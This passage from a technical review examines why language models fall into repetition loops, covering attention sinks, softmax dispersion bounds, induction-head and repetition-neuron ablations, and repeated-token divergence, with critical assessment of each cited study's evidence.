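Additional matches can even draw attention away from a sink. If the example also includes an opening marker with a score of 9, the marker receives 88% of the weight when there is one match, and the match receives 1.6%. With 20 matches, the marker's share falls to 67% and the matches' combined share rises to 25%. On an attention map, the head would seem to have shifted its attention from the sink to the repeated text, though its scores are the same as before.

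A real loop adds other tokens along with the matches, which limits the effect. If each copy is a 30-token sentence with one matching token, 20 copies give the matches 65% of the weight instead of 75%. The matches' share can't exceed 84%, however many copies follow.

A researcher can check whether a head has changed by comparing the weight on one match with the weight on one other token. The softmax divides both by the same sum, so the logarithm of their ratio equals the difference between their scores. In the example, this difference is 5 in every row. If it rose to 8, a single match would receive 75% of the weight, the same total that 20 matches together receive when the difference is 5. The ratio distinguishes these two cases, which look the same in a plot of total attention.

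The growing number of repeated copies may still help a loop continue. If a head promotes whichever token followed each earlier match, more copies give it more examples of the same next token. Attention would then help cause the repetition without any head malfunctioning.

### Why attention spreads out in long texts

In the example, each match lost weight as the text gained more of them. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a more general result. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores, and $n$ the number of tokens it can attend to. A token's exponentiated score is at most that of the highest-scoring token, and the sum it is divided by is at least $n$ times that of the lowest. So

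$$a_{t,i}\le\frac{e^{\Delta}}{n}.$$

If $\Delta$ has a fixed ceiling, every attention weight must approach zero as the text grows. Veličković and colleagues showed that $\Delta$ has such a ceiling in a transformer with a finite vocabulary. The transformer's layers are continuous functions and softmax attention produces only weighted averages, so the representations stay within a fixed range however long the text is. This limits the queries and keys, and therefore the scores.

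The effect appeared in a single head trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head identified that item's category correctly 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Guessing among the ten categories would give about 10%.

How soon this matters depends heavily on the spread, $\Delta$. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, $\Delta$ averaged 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B. At that spread and length, no token can receive more than 7.4% of a head's weight. But the largest spread in the model was 14.78, and at that value the bound stays above 100%, and so has no effect, until the text reaches 2.6 million tokens. One head in Gemma 7B had a spread of 32.74, which raises that length to more than 100 trillion tokens. Heads with spreads this large could therefore stay sharp throughout any realistic text.

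The theorem rules out permanent locking onto a single copy of a phrase or onto any fixed number of recent tokens. The last five tokens, for example, can together receive at most $5e^{\Delta}/n$ of the weight, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. The theorem doesn't rule out locking for a few thousand tokens, which is long enough to cover all the loops discussed so far. It also allows the total weight on repeated text to stay high indefinitely, because the number of copies grows with the text. This is why the matches in the 30-token loop could together approach 84% while the weight on each one approached zero.

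Some systems limit how many tokens a head can see, so the theorem doesn't force their attention weights to keep falling. Xu and colleagues, for instance, tested several methods that keep only 1,024 tokens in the KV cache, which holds $n$ at 1,024. The models they tested also looped with a full cache, so looping doesn't require this limit.

The same arithmetic weakens attention sinks as a text gets longer, so a head that was nearly idle in a short text may add more information from other tokens in a long one. This doesn't contradict Ran-Milo's theorem, which fixes the text length before the model is chosen. This weakening might contribute to errors in very long outputs, but it spreads attention more broadly, which is the opposite of head locking.

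### When attention feeds back into the output

The counting example describes attention but not what the model generates from it. Ildiz, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Self-Attention to Markov Models*, analyzed a simple transformer in which attention directly determines the next token. They related it to a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. In their model, the probability of generating token $j$ after token $i$ is

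$$\frac{m_j\,\pi_{ij}}{\sum_k m_k\,\pi_{ik}} .$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the head's fixed preference for $j$ when the current token is $i$, and $m_j$ is $j$'s share of the text so far. Because $m_j$ depends on the whole text, the result is no longer an ordinary Markov chain. A token becomes more likely each time it appears.

Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, with preferences of 2/3 and 1/3 whatever the current token is. If B makes up half the text, its probability of coming next is 1/3. When its share falls to 1/3, that probability falls to 0.20, and when its share falls to 0.20, the probability falls to 0.11. A small difference in preference thus produces a growing difference in probability as the model generates more text.

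Ildiz and colleagues proved that the expected share of the weaker of two tokens eventually falls below $t^{-q}$ after $t$ tokens, where $p<1/2$ is the preference for that token and $q=1-p/(1-p)$. With $p=1/3$, $q$ is 1/2, so the bound halves each time the text becomes four times longer. Narrowing can be much slower when the preferences are close. With $p=0.49$, the bound halves only when the text becomes nearly 50 million times longer. If the two preferences are equal, the theorem does not establish any narrowing.

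If every preference is above zero, even a weaker token will almost certainly appear infinitely often, though perhaps more and more rarely. In a simulation with six tokens and randomly chosen preferences, a single token came to dominate within 500 steps. When tokens could not follow themselves, two tokens came to dominate instead.

In this model, attention causes the repetition, but the head itself doesn't collapse, because its parameters stay fixed throughout generation. Its attention narrows because the output becomes less varied, and the output becomes less varied because the model samples from that attention. This is perhaps the clearest mathematical argument that concentrated attention can both cause and result from repetition.

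The model has only one layer and one attention head, with no skip connections or feed-forward network, so it leaves out most of what a language model contains. In this model, attending to a token raises the probability of that same token, whereas an induction head raises the probability of the token that came after the attended one. The model can generate only tokens already in the prompt, and its main version ignores word order. Ildiz and colleagues extend the formula to include position vectors, but their proof of narrowing covers only two tokens without position vectors.

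The paper suggests that its theorem explains repetition in large language models, and gives the example of GPT-2 repeating a whole sentence. The theorem doesn't cover loops of that kind. In a full model, other heads and the feed-forward networks could also counteract the feedback. The theorem shows that a head can produce repetition without changing, but not how often this happens in practice.

Greedy decoding can guarantee a loop regardless of how attention behaves. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats the entire context window as the state of a Markov chain. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite window has finitely many states. If it always picks the most probable token, drops the oldest token when the window is full and never stops, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat everything that followed. With a vocabulary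 of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, however, the number of possible states has about 4,700 digits, so this guarantee can't explain why models loop within a few thousand tokens.

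## Switching heads off or turning them down

Researchers can test more directly whether heads cause repetition in a full-sized model by changing the heads and seeing whether the model repeats itself less. Attention maps and theorems can't settle that question. Most studies that tried this chose heads for their ability to copy, without checking whether those heads had narrowed their attention. Their results are therefore evidence about whether heads sustain repetition, but only indirect evidence about head locking.

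### Asking a model to repeat a word

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, attribute what they call the repetition curse to induction heads. In this curse, a model repeats one or more tokens until it reaches its length limit. They induced it by asking the model to write a word such as "apple" a given number of times, doubling the number from 2 up to 512. When the number was above eight, they supplied the first eight tokens of the answer, so the model only had to continue.

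Wang and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. The models mostly overshot the requested number, and the overshoot grew sharply as that number rose, until answers ran past the length limit. Wang and colleagues argue that the models weren't simply counting badly, because they overshot far more often than they fell short. This argument is weak because bad counting would also make models overshoot. A model that has lost count has no signal to stop, and after 300 apples the most probable next word is another "apple".

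The models fell into runaway repetition early with common words and numbers, but often stopped too soon with rare tokens. Induction heads alone don't easily explain this difference, since Wang and colleagues identified them by their ability to copy tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

The task also can't separate one kind of copying from another. After "apple apple apple", a head that copies any recent token will promote "apple", whether it attends to the previous token, spreads its weight over all the copies or stays fixed on one of them. (The same kind of request can fail in the opposite way, with the model dropping the word and writing unrelated text, which is the subject of *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*.)

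### Finding the heads that copy

Wang and colleagues used activation patching to find the heads. They built texts from random tokens, with one pair of tokens in the middle and the first member of that pair again at the end. If the pair is "lamp river", the text ends in "lamp" and the model should predict "river". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on this text and store every head's output.
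2. Replace "river" with another random token and run the model again. It now has no reason to predict "river".
3. Repeat the second run once for each head, inserting that head's stored output from the first run.

A head's importance is the share of the lost prediction that its stored output restores:

$$I=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}}-\ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

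Here $\ell$ is the model's score for "river" before it converts scores into probabilities. If the score is 12 in the first run, 4 in the second and 6 after patching, the head's importance is 2/8, or 0.25.

They classed the top 2% of heads as induction heads, about 16 of the 784 in Qwen2.5-7B. They took the 2% cutoff from earlier work, but it isn't a natural boundary. One of the papers they cite for it, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed 1% and 3% of heads. Patching also selects heads by the information they pass on rather than by where they attend, so the group may include heads that aren't induction heads in the strict sense.

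### The toxicity ratio

The central measure in the paper is the "toxicity ratio", the share of all heads' importance that belongs to the induction heads at a given step:

$$\tau_t=\frac{\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{induction heads}}|I_h|}{\sum_{\text{all }h}|I_h|}$$

Wang and colleagues call a step toxic if the ratio is at least 0.65. If all 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B mattered equally, 16 of them would account for 2% of the total. For their share to reach 65%, those 16 have to matter about 89 times as much, on average, as the other heads. The threshold is demanding, but they give no reason for choosing it.

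In Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio rose sharply when Wang and colleagues asked for 512 repetitions and stayed fairly low on exam questions from two standard tests. This comparison is nearly circular, because they picked the heads that contribute most to copying a token and then found that these heads dominate a task that consists of copying a token. The same heads would probably dominate if the model wrote "apple" exactly 512 times and stopped. They could have tested whether a high ratio is a sign of failure by comparing successful and runaway repetition, but they didn't. It is also unclear how they measured importance on the exam questions, because the formula needs a correct token that the model can copy and a second version of the text without that token.

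Two lemmas with informal proofs accompany the measurements. The first is that once the ratio passes the threshold, its expected value at the next step is at least as high as its current value. The argument is that induction heads promote the existing pattern, which makes the text more repetitive and gives the heads more to copy. This feedback is plausible, and Ildiz and colleagues proved something like it for a one-layer model. But the lemma would fail as a general law whenever a model copies a long quotation and then returns to its own words.

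According to the second lemma, output entropy falls by at least $k\,\tau_t\log|V|$ at every toxic step, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $k$ is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the model gave every token equal probability before the step. It also treats the induction heads' share of importance as if it were the probability of the repeated token. Even if both assumptions were right, the lemma couldn't hold for long, because entropy can't fall below zero. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, whose logarithm is 11.9. With $k=0.1$ and $\tau_t=0.65$, entropy would fall by at least 0.77 per step and drop from the reported starting value of 4.8 to zero within seven steps, but the loops in question last for hundreds.

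Wang and colleagues found that entropy fell faster in toxic runs than in normal ones, at a rate of 1.7 against 0.3. However, *FOCUS & RePAIR* produced near-certain predictions just by writing the copies into the input, so a fall in entropy is weak evidence of which heads are responsible.

### Turning the heads down

To stop the repetition, Wang and colleagues divided each induction head's output by $\log(t+2)$, where $t$ is the generation step. This leaves the head with 40% of its normal output at the 10th token, 22% at the 100th and 16% at the 512th. The reduction depends only on how much the model has written, so it weakens the heads equally whether or not the model is repeating itself.

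They prove that this lowers the toxicity ratio. For example, a ratio of 0.65 at the 100th token falls to 0.29. This is little more than arithmetic, since shrinking some of the terms in a sum lowers their share of the total. The proof assumes that halving a head's output halves its effect on the prediction, which may not be true once later layers have processed that output. The result also doesn't imply that the model will repeat itself less.

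They then tested the change on Qwen2.5-7B with a request for 512 repetitions and compared it with two simpler ones.

| Change to the induction heads' output | Repetitions produced |
|---|---|
| Divided by $\log(t+2)$ | 118.9 |
| Divided by $t$ | 186.7 |
| Halved throughout | Ran past the length limit |

Logarithmic scaling stopped the endless repetition, but the model then fell well short of the number of repetitions requested. Wang and colleagues write that it accurately follows requests for up to 512 repetitions, but their figure of 118.9 is 23% of that number. By this measure, dividing by $t$ came closer to the target. Their caption doesn't suggest that 118.9 is the distance from the target, but even then the model would be off by 23%, which is hardly accurate.

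The other two rows are also evidence against the theory. Halving the heads' output didn't stop the runaway repetition. Dividing by $t$ cuts a head's output to 1% of its original size by the 100th token, yet the model went on to write the word more than 80 further times on average. Other parts of the model can evidently keep a single-word repetition going with almost no output from these heads.

The choice of the constant 2 is also puzzling. Wang and colleagues report that 1 suppresses repetition too little and that 10 damages the model's ability to learn from its prompt. But at the 100th token, constants of 1, 2 and 10 give divisors of 4.62, 4.62 and 4.70. The divisors differ much only for the first few tokens, so it is hard to see how they could lead to such different behavior over hundreds of tokens.

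The scaling raised the perplexity of generated stories, technical writing and dialogue only from 2.21 to 2.25, so it seems to do little harm to ordinary text. But Wang and colleagues didn't turn down randomly chosen heads as a control, so the improvement might come from disturbing the model in general.

### Removing heads from natural loops

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, did include random heads, and they studied loops that the model produced without being asked to repeat anything. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. They ranked the heads by how strongly each attended to the right earlier token in random sequences repeated four times. They then took 100 texts that had become repetitive under greedy decoding and switched heads off from where the repetition began.

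Doan and colleagues sharply reduced the number of repetitive outputs by switching off the top 3% of induction heads, or 31 heads. Switching off random heads also reduced the number, but by less. When the researchers switched off more than 3% of the induction heads, repetition came back.

This is better evidence than the word-repetition experiment, because general disturbance to the model can't alone explain the gap between induction heads and random heads. It could easily explain the random heads' own effect, since under greedy decoding almost any change to the model could switch which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first and end the loop.

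Doan and colleagues infer from the effect of random heads that many heads contribute to repetition, but they also infer from the rebound that only a small subset is truly responsible. These conclusions don't fit together well. The rebound could also happen because removing many heads damages the model, and a damaged model may start repeating itself for new reasons. In separate classification tests, they did see broken outputs as they removed more heads. If damage explains the rebound, 3% is roughly where the benefit of less copying most exceeds the damage, not the share of heads that cause loops.

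They switched the heads off by setting their attention weights to zero, which may have added to the damage because a head's output is never zero in normal use. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* instead replaced each head's output with its average over 500 long samples of ordinary text. That study also chose the random heads it removed for comparison from the same layers as the induction heads, because removing a head from an early layer can do more harm than removing one from a late layer. Repeating the loop experiment with both precautions would give a more accurate estimate of what the induction heads contribute.

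The experiment tests only whether heads keep a loop going once it has started, because all of them worked normally until the repetition began. It also doesn't test narrow attention on its own, because removing induction heads can remove broad attention too. When Saanum (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* repeated seven times, one induction head attended most to the most recent copy, while another in the same layer divided its attention about equally among all the copies.

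Attention knockout would come closer to testing head locking, because it stops a head from attending to certain tokens but leaves it otherwise intact. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* applied it to a task in which Llama-3-8B had to recognize letter sequences such as XHXH after seeing ten labeled examples. The table shows accuracy when the researchers altered 3% of the heads.

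| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 91.3% |
| Random heads removed | 79.7% |
| Induction heads blocked from attending to tokens that followed similar ones | 58.7% |
| Induction heads removed | 51.5% |

Since guessing gives 50%, blocking one pattern of attention caused most of the drop in accuracy that removing the heads did. The same method could test whether a loop depends on where heads attend. Researchers would block heads from attending to the latest copy of the repeated passage, then compare the result with blocking an equally long stretch elsewhere in the text.

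### Repetition neurons

Like attention heads, some neurons (the individual units in a model's feed-forward networks) respond to repetition. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) studied three English models and one Japanese model and found neurons that become more active as a repetition continues.

Doan and colleagues looked for such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B using 1,000 looping texts. They compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before a repetition began with its average activity in the next 30. The neurons whose activity increased most were concentrated in the later layers. The model has 458,752 neurons, so intervening on a few hundred of them can be much more precise than intervening on whole heads.

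A neuron can become more active without causing repetition, so Doan and colleagues also switched neurons off. Removing repetition neurons from the last fifth of the layers cut repetition by up to 40%, and removing those in the middle layers also reduced it. Loops therefore depend on more than attention, and an intervention can weaken them without changing any attention heads.

Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and activate repetition neurons, which then promote the next copy. Their evidence is that removing both groups did more damage on pattern-recognition tasks than removing either one. But if the groups formed a strict chain, removing either one should do as much damage as removing both. The larger combined effect suggests that the groups work partly independently. Measuring the neurons' activity after removing the heads would be a better test of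 the proposal.

### The cost of losing copying heads

The heads that sustain loops also help models do useful tasks. Doan and colleagues tested this on ten-example classification tasks in which Llama-3.1-8B had to tell patterned sequences of letters or words from random ones. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of patterned sequences that the model labeled correctly.

| Components switched off | Letter patterns | Word-pair patterns |
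|---|---|---|
| 31 induction heads | −75 to −77 | −53 to −63 |
| 31 random heads | 0 to −3 | −3 to −5 |
| 250 repetition neurons, late layers | −43 to −68 | −38 to −59 |
| 250 repetition neurons, middle layers | −2 to −7 | −2 to −5 |

Without its induction heads, the model labeled 15 to 38 percentage points more of the random letter sequences correctly, so the losses in the first row arose partly because it had become more inclined to answer that there was no pattern. Averaged over both kinds of sequence, the loss on the letter tasks was still large, at 19 to 31 points.

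Tasks like these depend heavily on matching repeated patterns, so suppressing the heads that do this may harm other tasks less. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compared 12 models and found that learning from a few examples, especially in larger models, depends mainly on other heads, whose activity encodes the task itself. However, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a model that was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at continuing repeated random tokens and also did worse on almost all of the tasks that involve picking an answer out of the prompt.

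Doan and colleagues recommend switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers, which reduces repetition with little loss of performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed translation quality by less than one point on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a human translation. Switching off the late-layer neurons lowered the same model's score by 4 to 12 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, a closely matched intervention on the late-layer neurons had effects ranging from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.9.

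### Natural loops and prompted copying

A model that writes "apple" because someone asked it to may not be doing the same thing as a model that gets stuck by itself. The best evidence on this point comes from Mahaut and Franzon, who compared the two situations in Pythia models. With greedy decoding, the 1.4-billion-parameter model fell into a loop on 82% of about 16,000 ordinary prompts, typically with a cycle of around 25 tokens. On sets of 1,000 prompts, the rate was 99% for the 70-million-parameter model and 83% for the 6.9-billion one. All three models repeated themselves on every prompt that already contained a repeated passage.

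Mahaut and Franzon found that most heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter model pushed weakly toward repetition in natural loops, whereas prompted copying relied on a few specialized heads while other heads worked against it. They calculated each head's contribution but did not switch heads off to see whether the loop stopped. The effect of removing a head can differ from its calculated contribution. A head with a small direct contribution may supply information that later heads need, and later layers may compensate when a head with a large contribution is missing.

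Their result helps explain the effect of random heads in Doan and colleagues' experiment. If many heads each add a little to a natural loop, removing any of them should weaken it somewhat. The larger effect of induction heads also makes sense if natural loops come to resemble prompted copying once the text contains repetition, as Mahaut and Franzon suggest. Induction heads may then sustain loops that something else started. Wang and colleagues' requests are prompted copying from the beginning, so the heads that matter there may not be the ones that lead a model into a natural loop.

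Natural loops and prompted copying also respond differently to randomness. In one example, the 1.4-billion-parameter model was given a line advertising a film download and repeated "Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download". With top-p sampling at a threshold of 0.2, it looped on a different film title, and at 0.6 it wrote an ordinary sentence about superhero films. When the prompt already contained the repeated line, the model kept repeating it at every threshold, even 1.0.

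Across the whole set, nearly all runs with thresholds below 0.5 still repeated text, but often a different passage. This fits poorly with the idea that heads cause the loop by fixing on one span, though they could still fix on whichever passage the model repeated first.

In the latest version of their paper, Mahaut and Franzon also followed both kinds of repetition through training. Prompted copying depends on a network of heads that specialize gradually, while natural repetition appears early and has no clearly defined circuit. If models loop before their copying heads have specialized, those heads can't be what first causes the looping, although they could make loops harder to leave later in training.

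*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* found something similar in small transformers during the part of training when the loss has stopped improving. The models' outputs were highly repetitive, and the representations of different tokens pointed in nearly the same direction. Early versions of Pythia and OLMo behaved in the same way. The researchers also intervened directly on attention and changed how severe the repetition was, which is causal evidence that attention plays a role. But the bottleneck they identify is that heads are slow to learn where to attend. This repetition comes from underdeveloped attention, whereas head locking would be a failure of heads in a fully trained model.

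In the latest version of their paper, Mahaut and Franzon also report that natural loops involve unusually high attention to tokens that carry little information. They interpret this as a fallback when the model can't find relevant context. This seems more like an attention sink than a head copying a recent phrase, but the two could overlap if the uninformative tokens are in the repeated passage.

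### Changing where heads attend

An older experiment changed heads' attention without removing the heads, for a purpose unrelated to loops. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) wanted to make GPT-2 Small's memory more like a person's. They showed 100 people passages of 52 to 107 words from spoken stories, two to four times in a row, and occasionally stopped them to guess the next word. People improved modestly with each repetition, while GPT-2 was nearly perfect after seeing a passage once. On one passage, the word-by-word correlation between the model's accuracy and people's fell from 0.87 at the first presentation to 0.24 at the second and 0.05 at the third.

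Vaidya and colleagues traced the difference to induction heads from layer 6 onward. They then added a bias to the scores of every head in one layer. The bias could favor nearby words, and it shrank with distance as a power law. In an example they plot, it raises the exponentiated score of the previous word by about 45% and that of a word 64 positions back by less than 1%. They fitted the bias to human answers on one passage and tested it on the other four.

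With the bias in layer 6, its heads gave more weight to the current word and less to the words that followed its earlier occurrences. The correlation with people rose by 0.2 on repeated presentations and fell by about 0.03 on the first. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising by more than 40%. Changing layer 9 instead gave a better balance, raising perplexity by about 15%. The bias helped somewhat in every layer, including those before layer 6, perhaps because earlier layers supply the information that induction heads use.

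Pulling attention toward recent words made the model worse at reproducing a passage, because the earlier copy lay more than 50 words back. A head locked onto the last few tokens would have the same difficulty in a loop with a long cycle, but it could help sustain a short loop, where those tokens contain a whole copy. Vaidya and colleagues measured how well the model predicted fixed text, without having it generate any, so their experiment doesn't show how the bias would affect loops.

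Changing where heads attend has reduced repetition in generated video. In *LoL*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied two models that generate video a few frames at a time and keep the first frames in memory as attention sinks. At certain moments, including one about 33 seconds in, the scene abruptly jumped back to the opening, whatever the prompt. Heads normally attended mostly to the frames being generated, but at these resets nearly all heads in a layer also gave large weights to the first frames. They attribute this to RoPE, whose rotations run at different speeds but partly realign at certain distances, in every head at once. When they gave each head its own set of speeds, the average score for reset severity fell from 30.5 to 3.9 in one model and from 34.1 to 6.1 in the other, and the videos had about as much motion as before. Altering more heads reduced the resets further. This is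 fairly strong evidence that heads acting together can cause repetition. But it is weak evidence about loops in text, because the heads attend to the start of the video, not to a recent span, and the resets come at fixed distances instead of building up from repeated output.

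## When repeated words are mistaken for the first token

A model can attend heavily to repeated text and still stop repeating it. When asked to write one word over and over, a language model may do so for a while and then switch to unrelated text. Researchers call this repeated-token divergence and have seen it in ChatGPT and the first two generations of Llama. In one example, LLaMA-1-7B repeated "poem" many times and then wrote about industrialization in the United States.

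In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues trace this failure to attention sinks. On their account, a long run of one word activates the mechanism that normally turns the first token into a sink. The repeated word draws heavy attention, but the model stops repeating it.

### How a repeated word becomes a sink

The process starts in the first attention layer, which Yona and colleagues studied most closely in Llama-2-7B. RoPE doesn't give this layer a token's absolute position, so the layer has to detect the first token another way. Its heads give a token's own key a low score and attend more to other tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so only its output is an unmixed value vector. That output differs so much from later tokens' outputs that a single neuron in the first feed-forward network perfectly separates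 the first token from the rest.

In the next layer, two "sink neurons" respond to the first token's output and add very large values to its hidden state (its representation at that point in the model). One of them is neuron 7890, which Li and colleagues also identified in ordinary text. Heads in later layers then attend to the token with these large values.

In a long run of one word, each copy can attend to other tokens, but nearly all of them are the same word with the same value vector. The average of identical vectors is the same vector, so the copy's output is almost what it would be if the word stood alone. The sink neurons respond, and the copy's hidden state grows with the number of repetitions until it is about as large as the opening marker's. In four layers that Yona and colleagues plotted, repeated copies of "the" drew about as much attention, averaged over all heads, as the first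 token does in a normal sentence.

They found sink neurons in all four models they tested, though the number of copies needed to create sinks varied widely.

| Model | Copies needed | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | 7003 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 7890, 10411 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 | 7310, 8572 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 198, 2427 |

The researchers identified these neurons by how much they contributed to the opening marker's hidden state, then set their outputs to zero. This shrank the hidden states of both the opening marker and the repeated words, which is good causal evidence that the same neurons enlarge both. It doesn't show that the neurons cause the divergence, because the researchers measured the size of the hidden states, not what the model wrote next.

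The account also has exceptions. In Llama-2, some words, including "Another", "bit" and "dust", never became sinks however the researchers repeated them. The first layer's behavior was specific to Llama-2, so the other models must mark the first token somewhat differently.

### Repairing the model

Yona and colleagues also wrote a patch that stops later tokens from activating the sink neuron. It records the neuron's value at the second token and copies that value to every later position, including those of generated tokens. The patch leaves the neuron's value at the first token unchanged, so the ordinary sink remains.

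The patched models kept repeating in example outputs, but the paper doesn't report how often the patch works. These examples are the only direct evidence that the sink neurons affect the output, so the last step of the explanation is less certain than the earlier ones.

The patch had little effect on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Llama-2's scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 points. LLaMA-1 lost 1.8 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and barely changed on the others. Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible, which seems fair for Llama-2, but Mistral's scores fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points on all five tests.

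The patch also relies on the second token being normal. If a text began with the repeated word instead of an opening marker, the second token would be in the state of a first token, and the patch would copy the wrong value to the rest of the text.

### Why a long run resembles a single word

The paper includes a theorem about what happens as the run gets longer. Let $S_n$ be a text with $k$ fixed tokens followed by $n$ copies of a token $x$, and let $T(S_n)_{n+k}$ be a transformer's final representation of the last copy. Then

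$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\left\|T(S_n)_{n+k}-T(x)_1\right\|=0,$$

where $T(x)_1$ is the representation of $x$ when it is the whole text.

The proof uses the bound of Veličković and colleagues, which says that no token can receive more than $e^\Delta/n$ of a head's weight. The $k$ tokens at the start can therefore receive at most $ke^\Delta/n$ between them, and the copies receive the rest. In the first layer, all copies have the same value vector $v$, because RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values. If no value vector is longer than $r$, the head's output differs from $v$ by at most

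$$\frac{2rke^\Delta}{n}.$$

Suppose the text starts with 10 other tokens, $e^\Delta$ is 50 and $r$ is 1. The bound is then $1000/n$. Two vectors of length 1 can't differ by more than 2, so the bound is uninformative until there are more than 500 copies. At 4,000 copies, it is 0.25. This may help explain why some models need so many repetitions before the copies become sinks.

The proof for deeper layers has a gap because it treats a layer's output at the last position as if it depended only on that position's input, although the heads also attend to every earlier token. The same argument about weights can fill the gap. For any chosen tolerance, only a fixed number of early copies differ from the limit by more than that tolerance, and their combined weight approaches zero as the run gets longer.

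The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last token's final representation, so these probabilities approach the ones it would give for the word alone. An instruction to keep repeating the word is among the first $k$ tokens, so its influence disappears. There is little reason to expect a model given only "poem" to produce "poem" next. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect divergence even without sink neurons, though only in the limit.

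### The first token loses its special status

Gu and colleagues measured first-token sinks on texts of one random token repeated 64 times. The sink rate was 0% in Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, compared with over 90% in each on natural text. It was still 62% in GPT2-XL.

This can be consistent with Yona and colleagues' finding that repetition creates sinks, because the sink rate counts only attention to the first token. If all 64 tokens attract attention equally, the first token's share falls far below the threshold.

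Gu and colleagues proved that, in models with RoPE, all the tokens in a text that repeats a single token have the same hidden state at every layer. They start with the same vector, and each attention head averages identical value vectors, so they leave the first layer with the same hidden state. The same argument applies to every later layer. If the first token has massive activations, so do all the others. The run doesn't need to be long, because there are no different tokens at the start to dilute.

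RoPE still lets a head's scores vary with distance, so the weights need not be exactly equal. If $\xi$ is the product of the query's and key's lengths, including the usual scaling, no token can receive more than

$$\frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi}+t-1}$$

of the weight at position $t$. With $\xi=2$, this limit is 46% at position 64 and 5% at position 1,000. The proof alone therefore doesn't guarantee a sink rate of zero in a text of 64 tokens.

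GPT2-XL keeps its sink because its learned position vectors make the copies distinguishable. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first position's vector with the fifth's, the sink rate fell from 62% to 0.2%. When they swapped the two vectors, the sink moved to the fifth token, with a sink rate of 58%.

*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast between GPT-2 and Llama 2 on repeated copies of "the". Bloom, which lowers attention scores steadily with distance, also lost its sink. But gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, kept its sink although it uses RoPE. Its softmax has an extra learned term in the denominator, so the weights on the tokens add up to less than 1. If that term equals the exponentiated score of one copy, the first copy outputs half of its value vector and the tenth outputs ten elevenths. Because the copies now differ, the model can tell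 the first one from the rest.

#### Testing the explanation

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested whether a token becomes a sink because its value vector stays unmixed. They used five models with RoPE and left out the opening marker. When the input was 64 copies of one token, the first-token sink rate was zero in all five models. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position had massive activations.

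They then made the first token different from the other 63. Later tokens mix two kinds of value vector, so only the first token's output stays unmixed, and the first token should become a sink again. In a separate test on ordinary text, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. The table shows the share of heads that treated the relevant token as a sink.

| Model | First token, when it differs from the rest | 16th token, before and after forcing |
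|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 77.5% | 0.7% → 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.4% | 0.1% → 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8% | 0% → 50.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 15.5% | 3.7% → 15.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.6% | 0% → 47.0% |

The explanation works well for the first three models. Mistral may respond weakly partly because it relies on the opening marker. On ordinary text, its first-token sink rate was 98% with the marker and only 3% without it. Pythia is harder to explain, because forcing a token to attend to itself created a strong sink, but changing the first token of a repeated run did not.

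Forcing the 16th token to attend to itself in just the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect in every model. Yona and colleagues also place the cause in early layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that any token in the first position produces massive activations in nearly all the models it tested.

### Why other repetitions persist

These findings have to be reconciled with evidence from Xu and colleagues and others that repetition reinforces itself. The number of copies probably explains part of the difference. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, gave models between 1 and 30 copies of a word and measured the probability that the same word would come next. In the three models tested this way, the probability rose and leveled off at about 20 copies. Short runs therefore encourage another copy, while the sinks that Yona and colleagues describe need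 hundreds or thousands of copies. In the experiment with induction heads, the models that overshot when asked for up to 512 repetitions may not have produced enough copies to diverge.

None of these studies tracked one model's probability of repeating a word from the first copy to divergence. Yona and colleagues measured the size of the hidden states as the run grew, but not this probability. The idea that repetition first strengthens itself and later breaks down therefore combines results from different models.

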